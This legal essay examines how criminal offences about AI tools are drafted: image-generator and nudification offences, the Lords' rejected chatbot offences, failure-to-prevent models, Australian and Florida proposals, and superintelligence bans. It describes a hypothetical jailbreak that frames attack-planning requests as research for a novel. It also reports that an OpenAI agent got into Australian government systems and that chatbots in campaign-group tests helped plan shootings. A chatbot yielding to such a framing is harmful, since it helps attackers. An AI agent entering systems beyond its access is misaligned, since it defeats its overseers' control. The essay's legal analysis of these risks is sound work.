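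The government left so much to regulations because testing methods change quickly and the material is dangerous to handle. This is reasonable, since a general defence for "research" would give collectors of abuse images an excuse. However, this approach puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. A large developer or an established charity can apply for authorisation, but a doctoral student who notices that a popular model produces abuse images may commit a crime by confirming it.

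The 1978 Act satisfied the principle of certainty but still applied to people whom nobody wanted to punish. Its drafters had no reason to consider them, because nobody in 1978 needed to make an indecent image to prevent others from being made.

### The older argument about hacking tools

A similar dispute arose earlier in computer security. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008, covers "articles" for use in hacking, including programs and data. It is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article intending that somebody will use it to commit a computer misuse offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

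Security professionals objected to the word "likely" and had little quarrel with the part about intention. The same password-guessing program is useful to someone breaking into computer systems and to a company checking whether its staff have chosen weak passwords. Someone who publishes such a program for free may be quite sure that a few of the thousands of people who download it will be criminals, but it is not obvious whether that makes the program "likely" to be used for crime.

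The Crown Prosecution Service dealt with this through guidance. It acknowledges that some articles have both lawful and criminal uses, and tells prosecutors to ask whether somebody developed the article solely for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. These questions are sensible, but the Act does not include them, so the publisher of a password program has to trust prosecutors to ask them.

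The conviction of Goncalo Esteves in 2018 shows where the offence works well. He ran a service that let people who wrote malicious software check whether antivirus products would detect it. Respectable companies also offer to scan a file with many antivirus products at once. Esteves's service differed from theirs in its customers and because he also sold software for disguising malicious programs. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison.

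The "likely" test would settle the case of the image company with 400 complaints more easily than either of the new sections, because by then the company plainly believes that people will misuse its model. But the test would also cover the company on the day of release, along with nearly every competitor, because any developer of a popular image model can expect some misuse. The 2026 Act avoids making every knowing supplier a criminal by focusing on the tool's purpose, although section 66I still covers some of them through the words "all the circumstances".

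### How the two sections score

| Question | Section 46A | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| What is the conduct? | Clear for tools built or altered for abuse images; silent on tools with several purposes | Clear for tools sold to undress people; a jury decides on general-purpose models |
| Who can commit it? | Makers, suppliers and possessors, with clear rules for hosts and directors | The same, without possessors |
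| What must they know or intend? | Not stated; probably intention for makers, while others must prove they had no cause to suspect | Nothing stated; the reasonable person's view of the tool's purpose takes the place of intention |
| What does it add? | The images were already illegal, but the tools were not | Creating the images was already illegal; supplying the tool was hard to prosecute |
| Could prosecutors charge everyone covered? | Yes, apart from testers without authorisation | Doubtful, if juries treat a weak filter as evidence of purpose |
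| Does the sentence fit the mildest case? | Mostly, since the mildest case is careless possession | Poorly, since a careless developer faces the same maximum as a nudification business |

Section 46A is better drafted than section 66I, though it was also easier to draft. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own a model trained on abuse images, so a narrow definition still covers most of the people Parliament was worried about. Nudification is closer to ordinary photo editing, and some of the worst tools are general-purpose products with a permissive setting. A narrower section 66I would not have covered those products. Parliament could still have reduced the uncertainty by creating a separate offence for careless suppliers, with a lower maximum penalty.

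Both sections would very probably survive a challenge under Article 7. Each clearly applies to the central cases, and under *Cantoni* a court would expect an AI company to take legal advice about the rest.

### The first months of enforcement

The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a ten-page guide to section 66I for the police, on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence came into force. The guide is non-statutory, so it cannot narrow the definition, and it is addressed to chief officers, not developers.

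It is unclear whether prosecutors have yet charged anybody under section 66I. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, data held by platforms and national borders have hindered investigations into fake intimate images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A tool's supplier is often easier to find than its users, because it has to advertise, but it may well be abroad. Both sections apply to British citizens and companies wherever they act, but contain no similar rule for foreign ones.

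Prosecutors with limited time will probably start with a British-run website that openly offers to digitally undress women. A conviction would be welcome to the victims, but the makers of general-purpose models would learn almost nothing from it about how the offence applies to them.

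## Defining a failure to prevent harm: chatbots and "reasonable steps"

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords added AI safety offences of another kind to the Crime and Policing Bill, against the government's wishes. Unlike the image-generator offences, which depend on what a tool is for, these would have punished people for what a chatbot produced, unless they could prove that they had taken "reasonable steps" to avoid it. The House of Commons rejected them and they are not in the Act, but their text shows how hard such an offence is to write. Officials in Australia and Florida have since made similar proposals.

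### What the Lords voted for

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed two main offences, whose text appears in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments*. Under the first, it would have been a crime to create, supply or make available an AI chatbot that produces any of three kinds of content:

- language promoting terrorist offences or "real world violence", or tactics or targets for them;
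- content that "threatens national security";
- content that "encourages activity which threatens public safety".

The second offence covered content that is illegal under the Online Safety Act 2023 and, if the user was under 18, several other kinds, such as content "detrimental to equality of treatment". Both offences also applied to people who failed to assess the risks or to deal with them. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a maximum sentence of five years.

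The conduct element is the weakest part of the definition. A chatbot that teaches a commuter how to break an attacker's grip has supplied tactics for real-world violence. A chatbot that tells a teenager the river is warm enough for a swim, or helps to organise a march, may have encouraged an activity that threatens public safety. The definition does not specify how likely or serious the danger must be.

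"Produces" is also unclear. It could mean that the chatbot has produced such content once, does so regularly, or would do so if asked in the right way. The House of Commons Library (2026) summarised the offences as covering a chatbot "that can make illegal content", which is the widest of these readings. Almost any general-purpose model can make such content, so on that reading nearly every developer would have needed the defence from the first day.

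The supply limb contains no express fault element. A court would normally presume one, but the drafters provided a separate defence for careful suppliers, which suggests that they meant to leave fault out. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, called them "strict offences", according to Parallel Parliament. To use the main defence, a supplier would have had to prove that it took reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and that it gave users an accessible way to report bad content. Another defence covered people testing a chatbot to make sure that it complied with the law. Unlike the exemption for image generators, it did not require a minister's authorisation, so it was more favourable to independent testers.

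Phrases like "threatens public safety" resemble public mischief, which the Lords refused to recognise in *Withers* and which described a crime by little more than its bad effect on the public. Public nuisance is a closer comparison, though it is narrower than Kidron's supply offence. Even at common law, public nuisance required negligence, which the Law Commission thought too low a standard of fault for a serious crime. Kidron's offence would have removed that requirement and left the defendant to prove that he had been careful.

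The second offence, by contrast, was too exact in places. A provider could show that it had managed the risks by meeting a long list of conditions, such as referring anyone who asks about health to the relevant NHS website and anyone who asks about an election to the Electoral Commission. A developer can follow instructions like these, but meeting them all would not have protected it from the supply offence if the chatbot still produced forbidden content.

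The list also contained a serious mistake. It required a risk assessment for a "companion chatbot" to ensure that the chatbot "has language and framing suggesting" that the user's relationship with it should exclude other relationships. The drafters must have meant the reverse. Courts can correct an obvious slip in an Act, but in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) the House of Lords warned that they may be unable to do so in penal legislation, where judges keep strictly to the words. The definition of a companion chatbot also depended on the term "regulated chatbot", which the amendments did not define.

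The first offence might still have survived a challenge under Article 7. Its phrases describe effects, an approach the Strasbourg Court preferred in *Hashman and Harrup*, and they plainly cover a chatbot that helps a user choose a target for a bomb. The offence does much worse on the Law Commission's questions, because prosecutors could not reasonably have charged everyone it covers.

### Criminal law or regulation

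Kidron was responding to a government amendment that gave ministers the power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act by regulations. She objected that the power did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and set no timetable, according to Parallel Parliament. Officials had told her they had drafted its scope as widely as possible and meant to narrow it later. She called the result "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". This criticism is fair, but it also applied to the first offence she proposed.

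Her case for a criminal offence rested on harm that had already happened and on weak enforcement. She told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after what she described as coercion and bullying by a chatbot. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings. One told its user "happy (and safe) shooting!" She argued that a family like Setzer's has nowhere to go because the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police cannot treat a chatbot as a perpetrator.

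She said that enforcement under the Online Safety Act had so far led to one fine of £55,000. Ofcom had announced others, including one of £1 million against a pornography company in December 2025, so she may have been counting only fines that companies had paid. Either way, the small number of fines is a better reason to make the regulator more active than to create a new crime, because the police would have to investigate the same companies, many of them abroad, and prove the case to a higher standard.

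Another of Kidron's amendments addressed the complaint about families more directly. It would have given each person a right not to suffer serious harm from the listed content, and let a court order the chatbot's provider to take or stop specified steps. This civil remedy would have been available before anyone was hurt, and unclear wording in it would not have put an engineer at risk of prison.

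The minister did not dispute the harm. He asked the Lords for time to "get that right with regulation through consultation", and reminded them that they could reject the regulations. Regulation suits part of the problem because a regulator can tell a company what it must change and then check whether the change worked, while a criminal court decides only whether the company was guilty on a particular date. However, ministers were asking Parliament to accept a promise of future regulations when Kidron's supporters already had a text.

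The Commons considered the amendments on 14 April and rejected them. It instead proposed requiring ministers to report by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards making the regulations, unless they had already put a draft before Parliament. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her offences, complaining, according to Parallel Parliament, that ministers had agreed to meet her only after laying their alternative. The Bill became law on 29 April, as Digital Policy Alert records, without any chatbot offence.

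Parliament dropped the amendment, so nobody can be prosecuted under it, but some legal commentary is out of date. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note dated 11 June, still describes the offence as a proposed amendment. Its advice that developers stress-test their safeguards is sensible nonetheless.

Before the vote in March, Kidron told ministers that if they could not accept her text, they should return with something "better described, narrow and to the point". Existing offences suggest how such a text might be drafted.

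### How existing crimes use the word "reasonable"

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a very open standard for a criminal offence. Prosecutors have nonetheless used the section for half a century against fairgrounds, hospitals, railways and building firms, and courts have gradually explained what the standard requires.

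The court first asks whether there was a real risk. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's cooling system contained bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that possible danger to people outside was enough, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anybody had breathed in the bacteria. In *R v Porter* (2008), a small boy at a private school was fatally injured when he jumped from playground steps. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because the risk had to be real and not "fanciful or hypothetical", and this risk was an ordinary part of childhood.

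If the risk was real, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case about a miner's death. The court weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The employer can leave the risk in place only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that a precaution cost slightly more than it was worth.

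Putting the burden of proof on the employer raised a question under the Convention, which presumes everyone charged with a crime innocent. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *R v Davies* (2002), reasoning that the employer has chosen to run a regulated business and knows best what precautions it took. But the court also gave weight to the absence of a prison sentence for offenders at the time. Parliament has since allowed sentences of up to two years for these offences. A court would probably examine a reverse burden more closely in an offence carrying five years in prison, as Kidron's did.

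The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a newer model, the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits the offence if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits a listed fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Senior managers need not have known about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The only penalty is a fine.

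The Act required ministers to publish guidance on those procedures, and the Home Office did so about ten months before the offence took effect. The guidance sets out six principles: commitment from senior management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, checks on business partners, communication and training, and regular review. A company that follows all six can still be convicted, but it knows what a prosecutor will ask for.

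Both of these offences concern a harm that can be identified without interpreting the word "reasonable". Section 3 is about health and safety, and most people know roughly what an injury is. The fraud offence requires an actual fraud, which other statutes define. Uncertainty about the precautions matters less as a result. A company whose agents commit no fraud, for example, never has to justify its procedures. Under the Lords amendments, by contrast, a developer could not be sure which content was forbidden or what steps would excuse it.

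### What gives an open standard its content

In health and safety law, codes of practice provide much of the detail about what the law requires. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, a defendant who did not follow a relevant approved code must satisfy the court that it complied with the law in some other way. Companies can therefore follow the code, which will normally be enough, or comply by a different method.

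*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case under an older factory law, shows how far a code can protect people who rely on it. Knitting workers had lost some of their hearing through years of noise below 90 decibels. A 1972 government code set 90 decibels as the level at which employers should act, although experts knew that lower levels harmed some people. The Supreme Court held by three to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two large companies with a better understanding of the risk had to act several years earlier. On the same reasoning, a company that builds its own frontier models and employs its own safety researchers could not rely on a code for as long as a small firm that only rents a model.

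Industry practice is weaker evidence. In March 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Reliable radio sets would have given the crews warning of the storm, but few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil appeal, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The rule promotes safety at the expense of certainty, since the owners learned only afterwards that following industry practice had not been enough. That objection would be stronger in a criminal case.

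Case law develops slowly. The Bribery Act 2010 contains a similar offence with a defence of "adequate procedures", which no jury considered until 2018. That jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company that had argued that a firm of its size did not need a detailed anti-bribery policy. Juries give no reasons, so other small companies can learn from the verdict that this defence failed, but not what would have succeeded. Companies usually settle such cases with prosecutors before trial, which further reduces the number of rulings.

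AI developers already have some of this material. The largest test their models before release and publish results, California requires them to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. These sources share a broad procedure of looking for dangerous behaviour, recording it and acting on it, but they give much less guidance on how safe a model must be. There is no accepted figure for how often a chatbot's safeguards may fail against a determined user, and a court choosing one would have no earlier criminal cases to guide it. Existing practice could therefore support an offence of failing to test at all, but an offence of failing to make a chatbot safe enough would need a new standard.

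### The Australian and Florida proposals

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into systems belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, and three other government systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a review. On 10 November he published its 18 recommendations and accepted them all.

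Recommendation 8, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks officials to consider two options for changing the criminal law. One is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model engaged in "harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. The other is a criminal penalty for the worst breaches of regulation. The government could choose both. Accepting the recommendation committed ministers only to studying an offence. There is no draft clause, and on 20 November EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the criminal changes as only possible. Ministers plan to introduce wider AI legislation in 2027.

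The phrase "harmful conduct" needs the most work. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials, in force since 2024, but it depends on somebody having paid a bribe. A model cannot commit a crime, so the new offence would need its own description of the harm. The incident that prompted the review is a good test of that description, because anyone who drafts the offence should be able to say whether it covers the incident. Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, because the agent had apparently obtained nobody's personal details, but he also said that it was serious. When a reporter asked whether it would have broken the proposed law, he did not answer directly, and perhaps could not have, since there was no draft to consult.

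One solution would be to apply the clause where a model does something that would be a listed crime if a person did it intentionally, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer. Using existing crimes would give the offence a core of settled meaning without attributing a guilty mind to the model. The list would also need to include causing death or serious injury, to cover a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice in apparent good faith.

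As worded, the recommendation makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors would probably have to prove it. This is fairer to defendants than the British models, though prosecutors would need a company's internal records to show what it could have done. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seemed to want something stricter, saying that there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under a reasonable-steps offence, a company could still make a version of that argument, because if it searched carefully for a danger and missed it, it may have done all that the law required.

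The government has also announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which could help define "reasonable steps". They include maintaining security, managing serious risks, reporting incidents quickly and allowing independent evaluation. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) explains that the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. If the offence covered every developer but the duties applied only to frontier companies, a small company could commit the offence without having been given guidance on which steps are reasonable.

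Florida's proposal is harder to assess because its supporters have said more about punishment than about conduct. In September the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, who was already investigating OpenAI over the university shooting, proposed new penalties for AI companies. CBS News summarised them as fines, monitorship and suspension from the state. These penalties address the problem that a company can't be imprisoned and a large one may treat a fine as a business expense. A monitor could also make a company change how it tests its products.

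According to WLRN's headline, the penalties are for corporations whose chatbots "contribute to crimes". This is a journalist's summary, not a statutory definition, but legislators should avoid the verb "contribute" because it could cover even a bus timetable or weather forecast that a criminal used. The existing law on accomplices is narrower because it requires a helper to intend the crime. If Florida removes that requirement, it will need another, such as knowing about a danger and failing to deal with it. The legislature would have to pass any new offence, and its next regular session begins in March 2027.

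| | What must have happened | Who proves what was reasonable | What explains "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords amendments | A chatbot produced listed content, some of it very loosely described | The defendant | A written risk assessment and a way to report content are required; the rest is left to the court |
| Section 3 of the 1974 Act | A business exposed the public to a real risk to health or safety | The defendant | Approved codes and decades of cases |
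| Failure to prevent fraud | Someone acting for a large organisation committed a listed fraud | The defendant | Official guidance, but hardly any cases |
| Australian option | A model engaged in "harmful conduct" | Apparently the prosecution | Perhaps the six planned duties |

### A developer that knows of a way round its safeguards

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. Its testers have asked the chatbot 5,000 times for help planning an attack on a crowd, and it has refused 4,990 times. All ten failures came from the same trick, presenting the request as research for a novel. A proper repair will take two months. A crude one is ready now, but it would stop the chatbot from helping with most crime fiction. The company publishes the test results without describing the trick, sets up automatic checks for conversations that resemble it, and releases the chatbot on schedule without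 either repair. Six weeks later, a man uses the trick to choose a time and place for a knife attack and wounds three people.

Under the Lords amendments, the company would have committed the supply offence unless it could prove the defence. The test report would probably count as a written risk assessment. The company would also lose the defence if it had not given users a way to report dangerous answers, even if it had taken every other precaution. The court would then have to decide whether automatic checks were a reasonable step when a repair was available.

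A court using the approach of the 1974 Act would have more to guide it. The testers' ten successes show that the risk was real, although they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will succeed, because the testers tried every trick they knew. The court would weigh that risk against the trouble of avoiding it. Two months' delay might be very expensive, and the defence could argue that the man would have found the same information with a search engine. But the option of a crude repair weakens the company's case, because annoying some novelists for two months is hardly grossly disproportionate to the benefit of making an attack on a crowd harder to plan.

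The company might reply that every rival's chatbot has a similar weakness. This reply has some force, because nobody yet knows how to make a chatbot that cannot be tricked. But the charge would concern one trick that the company knew about and could block, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that the rivals' carelessness would not excuse the company. A conviction seems more likely than not under this approach, but a lawyer advising the company the day before release could not have promised either result.

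Small changes to the facts make the case much easier. If the company had never tested the chatbot, it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps. The offence therefore gives companies a reason to test, whereas in manslaughter, under *R v Rose*, ignorance can protect a manager. If the company had applied the crude repair and the man had found a different trick that nobody had foreseen, it would have a good defence. If it had left the original trick working for a month after the attack, few juries would hesitate to convict.

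Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns dangers that a developer has found but not yet removed, and a code of practice could address these. Before releasing a chatbot, developers could be required to block every known method of getting it to help with killing people, even if this made it somewhat less useful to lawful users, or to show that they had done something equally effective. If the code had the same legal force as those under the 1974 Act, the company's lawyers could have told it before the release to use the crude repair.

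## Defining a forbidden capability or amount of computing power

A code of practice suits a product that the law allows once it is safe. In September 2026 a British MP and two members of the US Congress introduced bills that would instead make it a crime to build superintelligence at all, with maximum sentences of life imprisonment in Britain and 20 years in the United States. The drafter of such a ban has to describe a system that does not exist yet, in words that developers can apply to the systems they are training now. The two bills mostly define the system by what it can do. Several other laws go by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to establish but a weaker guide to the danger.

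### What the British bill counts as superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The government will not support it. Ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills without government support rarely become law, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), though their sponsors often introduce them to draw attention to an issue.

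The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The introduced version's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Under the Interpretation Act 1978, the singular normally includes the plural, so the change probably has no effect. Anyone relying on the other clauses should check them against the text that Parliament prints.

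Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is because it does not mention intelligence or compare the system with people, but the word "circumvent" makes it very wide. Few people would call a hacking model superintelligent, but if a hostile state used one to steal defence plans without the intelligence services noticing, the model would have circumvented them and damaged national security.

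Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Clause 3 requires none of these abilities. An earlier proposal that he supported was narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that proposal defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be able to do all three, and the word "autonomously" would probably have excluded a tool that a spy directs.

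"Serious damage" is an open standard, but it is not new. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 provides for life imprisonment where somebody knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer and intentionally or recklessly causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to national security. A person who used an AI system to attack the country's networks could therefore already face a life sentence. The Bill would also make the people who build the system liable, before anybody has used it.

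At that stage a court would have great difficulty deciding whether the system could displace the government, because nobody can safely find out by letting it try. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes a related objection to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, arguing that a rule that depends on the final outcome cannot apply until it is too late to enforce. The objection does not fully apply to a definition like clause 3, which depends on what a system can do and not on what it has done. Dangerous driving, for example, is a crime even when the driver hits nobody. But a court can compare a driver with millions of others, and it would have no such experience of superintelligence.

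The essay recommends banning specific earlier steps, with exact thresholds, as nuclear treaties do. It also recommends strict liability (guilt without proof of fault), which would be hard to reconcile with Article 7 for a crime that carries a life sentence. ControlAI followed the advice to ban earlier steps but mostly described them without exact thresholds.

### Precursor skills and presumed risk

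The Bill calls these earlier steps precursors. Clause 5 requires ministers to list four "precursor skills", and they could add more:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into doing serious harm;
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy services, staff or equipment;
- designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it "independently", which roughly means without meaningful human control over the important steps. The manipulation skill has the most careful definition, with an exception for persuading people to do things that the right to free expression protects. The other definitions are looser, so an AI agent that runs an online shop and spends the profits on advertising has the financial skill. The list of dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which includes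 every car, so a system that designs delivery vans might have the dangerous-technology skill.

The main offence is in clause 7. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include any designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. A court could therefore convict a developer who neither wanted nor expected to build superintelligence, and might never need to apply clause 3.

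The meaning of "material improvement" is therefore important. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. This is better than "seriously improper" in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, because it specifies whose judgement matters and what evidence to use. But "meaningful" is hardly clearer than "material", and experts may disagree about what qualifies. The test also depends on how much the system has improved, regardless of whether it has become good enough to be dangerous, so a student's model that goes from very bad to bad at hacking would count.

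Clause 13 gives this definition only "for the purposes of this section", where the offence is failing to take precautions that ministers prescribe and the penalty is a fine. Clauses 7 and 8, which can lead to a life sentence, use the same phrase without defining it. A court would probably apply clause 13's definition to them, but the drafters should have made this explicit.

Under clause 8, "reckless disregard" requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. The person must also have "failed to give due consideration to that risk" or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. This test can cover someone who never thought about the risk, which is negligence in ordinary criminal law. The Law Commission objected to common law public nuisance because it combined negligence with a possible life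 sentence.

The clause also presumes a substantial risk whenever the activities materially improved a precursor skill or were "materially connected" with one. It does not specify whether the defendant can rebut this presumption. Another presumption in the same clause applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out of the presumption of substantial risk.

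### A model that gets better at finding software flaws

Suppose a London company is training a coding model for customers who want to find and repair flaws in their own software. The company tests each version by giving it unsupervised access to 100 deliberately flawed computers. The old version broke into 12 of them, and the new one broke into 31.

The company's lawyers might argue that finding flaws is different from gaining unauthorised access. That argument would help if the model only read code and wrote reports. But the surest way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it, and the company's own test measures break-ins. Almost any expert would call a rise from 12 computers broken into to 31 meaningful. If the new version had broken into only 14, the difference could easily have been chance, and experts might disagree about whether the model had improved.

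If the company deliberately trained the model to break into computers, it has committed the intentional offence. Clause 7 expressly rules out a defence that the activities "were intended to produce benefits of any kind", so it would not matter that customers wanted the model for protection.

If the company only wanted a model that was better at programming, and the model also became better at hacking, prosecutors would have to use the recklessness version of the offence. The improvement would raise the presumption of substantial risk. The jury would have to decide whether the company had properly considered the risk, looking at its precautions and any warnings it had ignored. The company would have a reasonable defence if it had followed all the precautions that ministers prescribed, although the Bill does not make compliance a complete defence. The company could not have known before training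 whether the presumption would apply, because that depended on the result.

Clause 22 extends liability to individuals. Anyone who "participates in" activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it too. This could include a junior engineer who prepared the training data. She would have a defence if she could show that she did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it. She would probably fail on the second point because she knew that the model was meant to find flaws.

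A court might soften this reverse burden. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught carrying cocaine in a bag said that he did not know what was in it. The House of Lords thought that under the Human Rights Act, partly because the offence carried a life sentence, such a defendant needed only to produce some evidence that he did not know. The prosecution would then have to prove that he did. That approach would not help this engineer, though it would help one who did not know what her work was for.

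Under clause 17, the engineer and her chief executive face the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judge must consider each person's role and seniority, which makes a very long sentence unlikely for the engineer. The company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court must also order the company to forfeit the model and must normally have it destroyed.

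The Bill has no general exemption for safety testing. Testers sometimes train a model further to find out how well it could hack if a malicious user controlled it, and this training is an activity designed to improve a precursor skill. The main offences bind the Crown, so the problem would also affect the government's AI Security Institute. The drafters could solve it with an authorisation scheme like the one for testing image generators.

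### AI agents that run experiments

Clause 14 would make it a crime to intentionally engage in activities "falling within the description" of a precursor accelerant. Ministers would have to specify one accelerant, automated AI research, and could add others. The draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent while acting with "material autonomy". The research can be anything from choosing a hypothesis to designing computer chips.

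A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human being has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage".

A hypothetical laboratory tells 40 AI agents to find cheaper ways of training a small language model. Overnight, the agents generate 300 possible changes, choose 60, write the code, run the experiments and abandon whatever fails. In the morning, a researcher reads their summary and adopts three of the changes.

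The agents plainly influenced the methods. The researcher had approved the goal but none of the 60 experiments. The laboratory could argue that the whole night was one stage and that she had approved its method of trying things and keeping what worked. The prosecution would reply that a new stage began when the agents chose which experiments to run. The draft does not define a stage, so a court could accept either argument, and its choice could determine whether the researcher has committed a crime with a maximum sentence of life.

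The laboratory could avoid the argument by making the agents wait for approval, but the researcher might satisfy the test by clicking "approve" 60 times without reading anything. Clause 5, which defines an independent skill, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6, which defines material autonomy, has no such rule. The definition of material autonomy might therefore allow careless supervision while prohibiting an honest decision to let the agents work alone.

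Several cross-references are also wrong. Clause 6(3) defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which refers to itself; the drafters must have meant subsection (2). Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection creates no offence; the offence about precautions is in 13(9). Parliamentary staff would probably find these mistakes before a bill became law. If they did not, a judge might hesitate to correct them in a criminal statute, as the court warned in *Inco Europe*.

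### Whether ordinary work would be criminal

These clauses would cover much of what leading laboratories did in 2026 if they had done it in Britain. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Human researchers may have approved much of that work in advance, but it is hard to believe that they approved every stage.

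ControlAI would probably answer that the Bill is meant to do this. If automated research is the most likely route to superintelligence, a ban that allowed it would be useless, and common practice is no excuse for dangerous work. A criminal law can prohibit something popular and still be certain. The drafters could also point out that a company can keep using agents if people approve each stage, that clause 23 requires ministers to create a scheme for people who report accidental breaches, and that judges would reserve long sentences for those in charge.

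This is a good answer for the largest laboratories, which would at least know that they had to change how they work, but a much weaker one for people who pose no danger. Neither clause 7 nor clause 14 sets a minimum size, so a doctoral student could commit the clause 14 offence by leaving a coding agent to improve a program that sorts photographs of birds. Nobody would want to prosecute him, but he would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to. The self-reporting scheme would not help him much either, because he would have acted deliberately.

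The answer also means that the Bill's title and its definition of superintelligence are a poor guide to what it forbids. An accurate short description would be that it bans training AI systems to improve at certain skills, and bans letting them do AI research without supervision. MPs could then debate whether to make those activities criminal, and for whom.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

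The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and its sponsors revised both definitions within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to have them. Prosecutors could have argued that existing chatbots met this definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced version as requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is narrower, but a court would still need a list of tasks to decide what "most" meant. It would also have to choose whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert.

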